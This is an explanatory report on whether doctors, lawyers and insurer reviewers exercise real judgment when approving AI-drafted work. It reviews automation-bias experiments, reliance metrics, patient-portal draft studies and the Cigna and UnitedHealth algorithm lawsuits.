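# Keeping professionals accountable when AI drafts the answer

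## What counts as judgment, and what counts as a rubber stamp?

Doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals increasingly work from AI drafts of documents such as replies to patients, scan readings and court filings. The professional looks at the draft, changes it or leaves it alone, and then signs off, giving the formal approval that makes them answerable for the work. Senior doctors have long countersigned trainees' notes in the same way, and law firm partners have long put their names to briefs that associates wrote. An AI draft differs from a trainee's mainly in that it arrives in seconds, reads fluently even when it is wrong, and is right often enough that approving it unread usually does no harm.

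Suppose a patient who has just started a blood-pressure tablet asks through her clinic's online portal whether she can keep taking ibuprofen for her knee. When her doctor opens the message, there is already an AI-drafted reply saying that occasional ibuprofen is fine and that she should get in touch if the pain lasts. The doctor can send it, edit it or start again. Clinics have tried such drafts on real inboxes, mostly in the Epic record system. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in those pilots made little use of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. The drafts did not reliably save time either. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 primary care replies, in which physicians with access to drafts spent longer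 reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer messages. Examples from the study show physicians keeping the pleasantries and rewriting the substance. A log that only counted edits would not show whether they had changed the substance or just the pleasantries.

Suppose an associate at a law firm asks a research tool for a brief and gets back fifteen pages with thirty citations. The partner who will sign it has an hour before the deadline, and some of the cited cases may not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer filed a brief citing cases that a chatbot had invented, and courts have since issued a growing number of decisions about fabricated authorities. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a dispute in which neither the filing lawyer nor the trial court caught the invented cases. The trial court relied on them in its order, which an appeal court later vacated.

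The three main ways to try to keep the doctor and the partner thinking are withholding, friction and a required signature. In withholding, the tool gives evidence, hints, questions or criticism but no answer, so the professional has to supply the conclusion. The argument is that people with nothing to copy must reason for themselves. Friction leaves the answer in place but puts a deliberate extra step, delay or warning before its use. Some friction is also cognitive forcing, a design that makes users think about the case before they can accept the AI's answer. In one form of cognitive forcing, called deciding first, the professional records an answer before seeing the AI's. The hope, as *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) puts it, is more reflective engagement and less uncritical acceptance. A required signature attaches a name to the work without changing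 the answer or how the professional gets it, on the theory that people will check work they have to answer for. Whether any of these designs keeps professionals using their judgment, or only settles in advance who takes the blame, depends on what one means by judgment.

### A test for judgment

A professional has exercised judgment on a case if different evidence would have changed the decision, even with the same advice from the AI. In the ibuprofen example, the doctor sends the draft unchanged, and the advice is sound because the patient's last blood test shows healthy kidneys. Suppose the test had instead shown poor kidney function, which makes ibuprofen risky alongside many blood-pressure drugs, and the draft had been word for word the same. The clinic's log of the original case would be identical whether or not the doctor would have caught the problem. If she would have noticed it and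 held the reply back, her approval in the original case was a judgment, although she altered nothing. If she would have sent the reply anyway, she was rubber-stamping, which means approving an AI output without an examination that could have led to its rejection.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a paper on software that matches patients to clinical trials, describes a stricter version of the idea, which it calls self-faithfulness. It is stricter because the decision-maker must also name the fact that mattered, and changing that fact should change the decision. For example, a patient judged ineligible because a trial admits only stage IV cancer should be judged eligible if the disease progresses to stage IV.

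The test is different from comparing the decision a person made with AI to the one they would have made without it. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) uses that comparison to define when an AI caused a decision. In its example, a clinician using AI image reading misses a cancer that they would have found alone. The comparison measures the AI's influence, but a person can be influenced by AI and still exercise judgment. A radiologist who changes her mind after looking again at a shadow because the software flagged it, and agrees that it is a tumour, has still judged the image.

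The bar for judgment is low. A doctor who weighs a blood result but misreads it has still exercised judgment, even if poorly. Nobody can apply the test to a single past case, because that would require replaying it with different kidney function to see whether the doctor's reply changed. Applying the test takes many cases or an experiment.

UK data protection law draws a similar line. It treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists what such involvement requires in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect it, be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant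 data into account. Most of these requirements concern what the reviewer is able to do, but a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* shows why ability is not enough. A recruiting manager has every candidate's answers on screen, along with a red, amber or green score. The manager studies the green candidates but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated, even though a human made each one. The same person, with the same authority, can exercise judgment on one file and rubber-stamp the next, so each decision has to be classified separately, whatever the reviewer's role.

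### Accountability, liability and moral responsibility

Accountability means having to explain and justify a decision to someone who can judge it. Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty for harm. Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) ties it to three conditions: the person had the causal power to make a difference, knew enough about the situation, and had control over their own actions. Contributing to the outcome is distinct from all three concepts. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) separates a person's role, the duties they answer to others for, from their causal share in the result. Douer and Meyer warn that this share can be small even when the formal role is large.

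Suppose the partner signs the brief without opening it, several of the cases it cites turn out not to exist, and the court fines her. She is fully liable, and she is also morally responsible because she could have read the brief and chose not to. But she exercised no judgment, since she would have signed it whether the cases were real or invented.

A junior doctor whose hospital sends her three hundred AI-read scans to approve in an hour is in a different position. Her name is on every approval, and she may still be liable for a missed tumour, but the moral case against her is weaker because she never had time to know what she was approving. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this arrangement "fictional human oversight", in which the reviewer appears to have control but lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. Sterz and colleagues describe a related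 failure, the "pseudo-option", in which a reviewer seems able to intervene but cannot make any relevant difference. Their plainest example is a stop button that does nothing.

The knowledge condition can also fail slowly. Deskilling happens when professionals lose a skill they had. Never-skilling happens when trainees don't acquire a skill because AI does the work that would have taught it. A reviewer in either position may read every draft with care and still be unable to spot its errors.

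### How experiments measure reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition, in which people use the machine's output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias leads to over-reliance, which means accepting wrong AI advice. Under-reliance is the opposite error, rejecting correct AI advice. An override is any decision that departs from the AI's advice, and it can be good or bad.

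Researchers measure over-reliance by planting wrong advice. Much of the medical evidence concerns clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians advice about a particular patient, such as a diagnosis, a warning or a treatment. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a typical design by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. This design in effect applies the test for judgment, because it pairs the same kind of suggestion with images that support it and images that do not, and checks whether the reader's answer follows the image. As Sánchez points out, a tool that erred on 12 cases in 40 would be far worse than those in clinical use, so such experiments show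 that readers are susceptible but not how often wrong advice misleads them in practice.

Several scores come out of these experiments, and some of the simplest are the least informative. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction takes only the cases in which the person at first disagreed with the AI, and gives the share in which the person came round. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and object that neither number shows whether the person was right to agree or to switch. Two further measures, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas, repair this by using the correct answer as well:

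- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person started out wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person started out right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person stayed with the right answer.

Scoring people's responses to right and wrong advice separately can change what a result means. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to the AI's advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance (taking good advice and refusing bad) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not make participants better at catching errors. Participants correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

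Recording a first answer also helps show whether the AI changed the decision. Without that record, a doctor who would have made the same wrong diagnosis alone can appear to have over-relied on the AI. For this reason, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people answer before seeing the advice. But this procedure also makes people decide first, so much of the laboratory evidence on reliance may describe people whom the experiment had already made to think. Most of them were also novices, as 20 of the 22 studies used lay participants or crowd workers.

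### A thousand cases

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 900 right, and three reviewers each review all of them. Reviewer A approves everything. Reviewer B examines the cases and overrides 43, correcting 25 of the AI's errors and making 18 right answers wrong. Reviewer C also overrides 43, but picks them at random. Since one in ten of the AI's answers is wrong, C's overrides will on average correct 4.3 errors and make 38.7 right answers wrong, leaving 900 + 4.3 − 38.7, or about 866, right answers.

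| Reviewer | Agreement with the AI | Errors corrected (of 100) | Right answers spoiled (of 900) | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| B, examines the cases | 95.7% | 25 | 18 | 907 |
| C, overrides at random | 95.7% | about 4 | about 39 | about 866 |

B and C agree with the AI equally often, so approval records alone can't show whether either of them used judgment. To tell them apart, someone has to know the correct answers. B overrides 2% of the AI's right answers and 25% of its wrong ones, so B's decisions respond to evidence against the AI. C overrides 4.3% of each. B is still not a very good checker, since B approves three in four of the AI's wrong answers.

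In signal detection theory, a standard way of scoring people who have to pick out a signal from noise, *sensitivity* measures how well a reviewer tells wrong answers from right ones. It equals Z(H) − Z(F), where H is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer overrides, F is the share of right answers that the reviewer overrides, and Z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Sensitivity is about 1.4 for B (−0.67 + 2.05) and zero for C. It is undefined for A, who never overrides, because H and F are both zero and Z has no finite value at zero. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory to advice-taking, and treats the ability to tell good advice from bad as separate from a general tendency to accept or reject advice.

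Independence from the AI is not enough to show judgment either. Douer and Meyer measure the human share of a decision as H(X|Y)/H(X), where X is the human's decision, Y is the AI's output and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The ratio is the fraction of the uncertainty about the decision that remains once the AI's output is known. Reviewer A scores zero, as one would want. But if the AI answers yes and no equally often and the overrides fall evenly on both, B and C each score about 0.26, so a reviewer who occasionally tosses a coin gets as much credit as one who reads the file.

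Final accuracy is also a poor guide because A, who did nothing, finished only seven cases behind B. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who work on job tests that allow candidates to use AI, use the term "AI floor" for the success rate a candidate would get by copying alone. Here the floor is 90%, so a hospital that reported A's 900 correct answers as evidence of careful review would be reporting the quality of its software. Equal accuracy can also hide a change in how people decide. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a theme was present. People who saw an AI recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence than those who had no AI, though the two groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

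An employer with only an approval log therefore can't easily tell judgment from rubber-stamping. Sánchez notes that a near-zero override rate may reflect uncritical acceptance, an accurate model, easy cases or a workflow that gives no chance to disagree, and that a high rate may come from clinicians tired of alerts. To tell B from C, someone has to establish the right answer for a sample of cases, including approved ones, or slip known errors into the queue. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts this kind of testing with checklists, on which an auditor confirms that staff have been trained and that a stop button exists. Checklists take little effort, but all three reviewers could pass one. Testing whether reviewers catch wrong outputs takes expertise and staff time, and a result from one workplace may not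 apply to another.

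## How often do clinicians accept AI advice that is wrong?

In experiments, clinicians have followed wrong AI advice in between a quarter and four-fifths of cases. The rate depends on what the clinician already knows, how easy the advice is to check and how the tool presents it. Nearly all the figures come from test cases, often with errors that researchers inserted.

### Planted errors

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported how 27 radiologists responded to AI suggestions, 12 of which were wrong. When the suggestion was right, readers at every level of experience put about 80% of the mammograms in the correct category of BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers got 19.8% right, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%. Every reading came with a suggestion, so nobody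 knows how the radiologists would have done alone. The gap between 80% and 20% for inexperienced readers reflects both the help they got from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

Doctors who had taken a course in judging AI output also accepted wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (NEJM AI, 2026), reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*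 (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, and for sensible next steps.

Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, against 73.3% for those with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the leading diagnosis alone was 90.5% in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. These averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation lowers the score of a doctor who reads it. They appear to cover all six cases, although only three contained errors, and according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all. The trial can't show whether the training helped because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained comparison group.

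### Errors that doctors would have made anyway

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro recorded an AI's suggestions even when doctors couldn't see them, which is one way to separate over-reliance from errors the doctors would have made alone. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid's public health service held 260 spoken consultations with a language model playing the patient, using 40 difficult cases the researchers had picked. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, a diagnostic "copilot" followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, brief reasons for them and questions to ask. In the other 120, it ran without the doctor seeing its output.

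Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. The right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the copilot and 62.3% without, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases. But the copilot's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it, and in 29 of those (56.9%) the doctor's first diagnosis matched the error. When the wrong suggestion was hidden, doctors still matched it in 19 of 47 cases (40.4%), so most of the matching errors would probably have happened without the tool. The adjusted difference between these two rates was 17 percentage points (confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), so the true effect could be nil or very large.

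When the copilot was right, the doctor's first diagnosis in the study matched its suggestion in 73 of 89 consultations where the suggestion was visible (82%) and 47 of 73 where it was hidden (64%). Showing the suggestion therefore raised agreement by about 18 percentage points when it was right and about 17 when it was wrong. If the two effects really are that similar, the doctors did better mainly because the copilot was right more often than it was wrong, and they had little success in telling its good suggestions from its bad ones. The numbers are small, and the study's listed affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the copilot.

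An AI can also mislead by flagging nothing. In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Among cancers that the AI had missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press account, adds that the readers' eyes settled on those cases less often and for less time. The difficulty of the images can't explain the fall, because the same readers caught most of these cancers without AI. However, the experiment had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately chose a test set with many AI errors.

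### Learning from what happens to patients

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors discover a tool's faults over time by seeing how their patients fare. In the first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented illness. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients highly sensitive to an invented drug and the other half barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were in fact meaningless, since 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

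The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups (the 70% recovery rate minus the 20% rate), but they gave it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

The physicians' own choices had helped make the AI's label look correct. They treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the other group. A physician who only remembered who got better would have thought the AI was right. To find the mistake, physicians had to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients, but the average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

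That explanation fails for the second experiment, in which 118 other physicians gave a drug that did nothing. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. The physicians still treated 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated the drug at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively.

Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in anonymous internet volunteers, so medical training seems to have given little protection. But they concede that deferring to the label may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, had no patient histories, and had no reason to think the AI was experimental. In ordinary practice, doctors are taught to follow validated classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons justify the decision to treat better than they justify the final ratings, which the doctors gave after they had just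 seen the drug's results in 60 patients.

### Experience and ease of checking

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that AI support only sometimes improved clinicians' decisions. Experienced clinicians may gain less from it than inexperienced ones, although the studies disagree. The review also found that clinicians' existing attitudes to AI affected whether they accepted its advice. In Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, however, physicians who liked AI, or who thought this particular AI reliable, followed the labels no more than the others did.

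The evidence is clearer that experience protects people from wrong advice, at least on tasks they know well. *Automation Bias in Mammography* shows partial protection. Another imaging experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look at 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. Some marks pointed to aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers called those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With 30 readings in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers.

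A larger study supports the same conclusion. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on diagnosing skin conditions with AI help. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, reports that the physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to its errors noticeably more than experienced doctors did. Xu explains that experts can compare the AI's reasoning with what they already know, whereas novices take the reasoning as part of the evidence. This would also account for the result in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, whose participants averaged 11 to 13 years of professional experience but knew nothing about the invented disease, so their experience gave them no independent answer to compare with the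 AI's.

The difficulty of checking the advice may matter as much. A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at the marked spot, but checking a proposed diagnosis for a complicated patient takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI has helped more reliably with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, but calls this a hypothesis that no trial has tested directly. The hypothesis fits the eye-tracking results, since when the AI marks nothing, a reader can only check that by searching the whole image again. The aneurysm experiment complicates the hypothesis, because a quick check only helps readers who can recognise what they are looking at, and the inexperienced readers were misled even though they could look straight at the marked vessel.

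Some evidence suggests that an outside check on the AI helps. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and planted errors in three of six cases. Along with each recommendation, one group saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating that the researchers had derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations.

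In the copilot simulation, the copilot raised accuracy by 43.9 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 7.7 points in the easiest. This may not contradict the idea that hard-to-check advice is the most dangerous, because the researchers defined a case as hard if doctors without the copilot got it wrong. Some cases will have looked hard or easy by chance, which would produce a pattern like this even if the copilot's effect were the same in every case. Cusacovich and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis for later studies.

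In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Some of what researchers measure as automation bias may therefore be the ordinary difficulty of disagreeing with a confident colleague.

### Do explanations make wrong advice more persuasive?

An explanation could help a doctor spot a wrong answer, or it could make that answer more convincing. To compare types of explanation, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI advice, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five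 diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in the advice.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain answer. The plain answer and the ranked list each produced smaller gains over no AI, but these gains could have been due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors, but their figures on how often radiologists followed the advice only partly support this.

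| Form of GPT-4's advice | GPT-4's first answer was right | Radiologists followed it when diagnosis and explanation were right | Radiologists followed it when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Radiologists accepted wrong advice at almost the same rate whether it came with step-by-step reasoning or as a plain answer. Step-by-step reasoning had an advantage over the plain answer partly because GPT-4 was right more often when asked to reason in steps. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the AI was right. It disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases on which all three versions were right or all three were wrong, but that excluded the cases where the form of the advice could have mattered most.

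The result for the ranked list is more worrying. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. That is plausible, but the rates for wrong advice come from few cases (four of the 20 for step-by-step reasoning, seven for the list). The different versions also did not always fail on the same cases, so the list may have been wrong about patients whose true diagnosis was harder to identify.

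In the dermatology study, explanations from a language model improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right but reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong, according to Columbia DBMI. Physicians were better at resisting wrong advice, but they too deferred more when they saw the explanation before forming their own view. In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that the people who stand to gain most from AI are often the most easily misled. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies and found that explanations can raise clinicians' trust in AI recommendations, including wrong ones. They therefore want researchers to measure whether clinicians trust the right advice, rather than treat higher trust as a success in itself.

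### From test cases to working clinics

The number of wrong answers that reach patients depends on how often the tool errs and how often clinicians accept its errors. If clinicians accept 60% of wrong advice, a tool that is wrong in 30% of cases, as in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, leads to 180 accepted errors per 1,000 cases, while a tool that is wrong in 2% leads to 12. The acceptance rate may also depend on the error rate. A clinician who has seen a tool succeed hundreds of times in a row may check it less than one who has just caught two errors in an afternoon. If so, experiments with many errors would understate how often clinicians accept wrong advice from a more accurate tool.

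Written cases and simulations also remove much of what doctors normally use to catch a mistake. The Madrid doctors could not look anything up, ask a colleague or order a scan. On the other hand, none of the participants in these experiments had patients waiting, and nobody came to harm if they were careless.

The best evidence from live practice comes from breast screening, and it is encouraging. Sánchez summarises the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening found more cancers with AI (6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0), and fewer surfaced between screening rounds (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). If radiologists had become much less careful when the AI flagged nothing, more cancers should have surfaced between rounds in the AI group. Some radiologists may still have missed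 cancers they would have caught without AI, but overall the AI's help at least made up for those misses.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports contrary evidence on language models from a trial at two hospitals in western China. The 2,069 patients either talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or went straight to the specialist. The chatbot took a history and wrote a report with suggested diagnoses and tests, which the specialist read for about 15 seconds before the consultation. The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish consultation notes written with a chatbot report from those written without one. The classifier did no better than chance, and the notes did not differ significantly in their history, examination, diagnoses, tests or treatments. Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence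 against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content".

The trial provides good evidence that specialists did not paste the chatbot's report into their notes, which the design had made difficult. They saw the report on the patient's phone so that they could not copy it. The trial provides much weaker evidence that the suggestions had no influence. Of the 72 specialists who found the chatbot useful for decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. If a doctor adopts a suggested diagnosis and writes it up in their own words, the note looks like any other, especially if the doctor would usually have reached the same diagnosis alone. Where the specialists had recorded a diagnosis, it nearly always agreed with the chatbot's. The researchers had experts rate the quality of the reports but did not identify the wrong ones and track what the doctors did with them,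 so the trial does not show how often specialists accepted the chatbot's errors.

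## Does a required signature make people check?

Hospitals, insurers and regulators that require a professional's signature assume that the signer will have to answer for the work, will therefore examine it before signing, and will find errors by doing so. Any of these assumptions can fail. A doctor may be formally accountable to people who never question her. She may expect questions but have no time to open the file. Or she may read every line and still miss the mistake, as most of the inexperienced radiologists did when the mammography software misled them.

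### Doctors sending drafted replies

In 2025, Biro and colleagues published a study that simulated the kind of inbox where a doctor might find the ibuprofen reply. They gave 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained an error. One had a typo in the name of a drug, one gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four.

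Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* also reports that between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits. So of 20 doctors with a typical faulty draft, seven to nine sent it unchanged, about seven fixed the error, and the other four to six edited the message but left the error in. Some of those who sent it unchanged may also have read it closely without noticing anything wrong.

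Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts had made the doctors less vigilant. In the survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use, although all but one had just sent a patient a message containing an error.

The simulation shows that most errors can get through despite sign-off. It can't show whether sign-off helps, because it had no comparison group of doctors who didn't have to approve messages. The patients were also fictitious, so the doctors faced no risk of complaints. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found near-universal editing in live pilots, which suggests more care, but an edited draft can still contain the error. Careful checking also takes up the time that drafts are meant to save. A study described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time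 When Writing to Patients* (2026) found that errors and unnecessary detail in drafts can leave physicians with more editing to do, so doctors have a reason to skim if their clinic adopted drafts to answer messages faster.

### Denials signed in bulk

Two American lawsuits concern insurers whose clinicians allegedly signed off on an algorithm's decisions. In the first, patients are suing Cigna over software called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The plaintiffs say that PxDx denied more than 300,000 coverage requests in two months of 2022 and that doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each (Swift, 2025, *Cigna can't escape US allegations of illegal AI use in denying medical claims*). At that pace, 300,000 denials would take 100 hours of doctors' time. If the figure is right, doctors can have based hardly any of those decisions on the patient's file.

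Cigna calls the suit baseless. The company said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, in a statement quoted in Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. That defence has had some success. Judge Dale Drozd accepted that three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. But in March 2025 he let other claims go ahead. Cigna's own rules, which require a human doctor to evaluate the need for care, counted in the plaintiffs' favour, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

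One of the three named plaintiffs left the case on 12 August 2026 (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). Later that month, the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court's existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

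The second lawsuit is about pressure more than speed. UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to project how long older patients would need care after leaving hospital. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) sets out the plaintiffs' allegation that the companies used it to deny care that patients' insurance agreements covered. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises reporting by the health news site STAT that managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the number of days the algorithm projected. If that is true, these employees did have to account for their decisions, but for any departure from the algorithm.

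UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* said that it is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. The March 2026 order required UnitedHealth to disclose records on whether it had designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August 2026, nearly three years after the families of two dead patients filed the suit, the parties were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence.

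Neither case has reached trial, so the accounts of what the reviewers did with each file are still allegations. But the lawsuits already show that a signer may rarely have to explain anything to the person affected. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that some insurers have denied that an algorithm handled the plaintiffs' claims, and that plaintiffs find it difficult to prove otherwise. A patient who can't find out how the insurer reached its decision has little basis for questioning the doctor who signed it.

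### Call workers who overrode wrong scores

People sometimes check. Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that turns hundreds of items of administrative data into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation. The county later discovered that a glitch had fed wrong values into the model, so some of the scores workers saw had been too high or too low.

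De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. Although the displayed scores were similar, the workers' decisions followed the evidence, as the test for judgment requires. Outcomes also supported the workers' decisions. Among the cases in that band that they sent for investigation, the county later provided services in more than half of those with a wrongly low score, compared with 15% of the rest.

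Workers were worse at discounting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those wrongly given that label. In the lower bands, they showed no clear sign of discounting inflated scores.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the workers' conditions, but they suggest several reasons for the result. The workers could open the underlying records, where the values were correct even when the tool had misread them. They had time to look, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Many of the errors were mild, and a "correct" score is only the output the model should have given, which may still be wrong about a child. Some mismatches arose because information about a family changed after the call.

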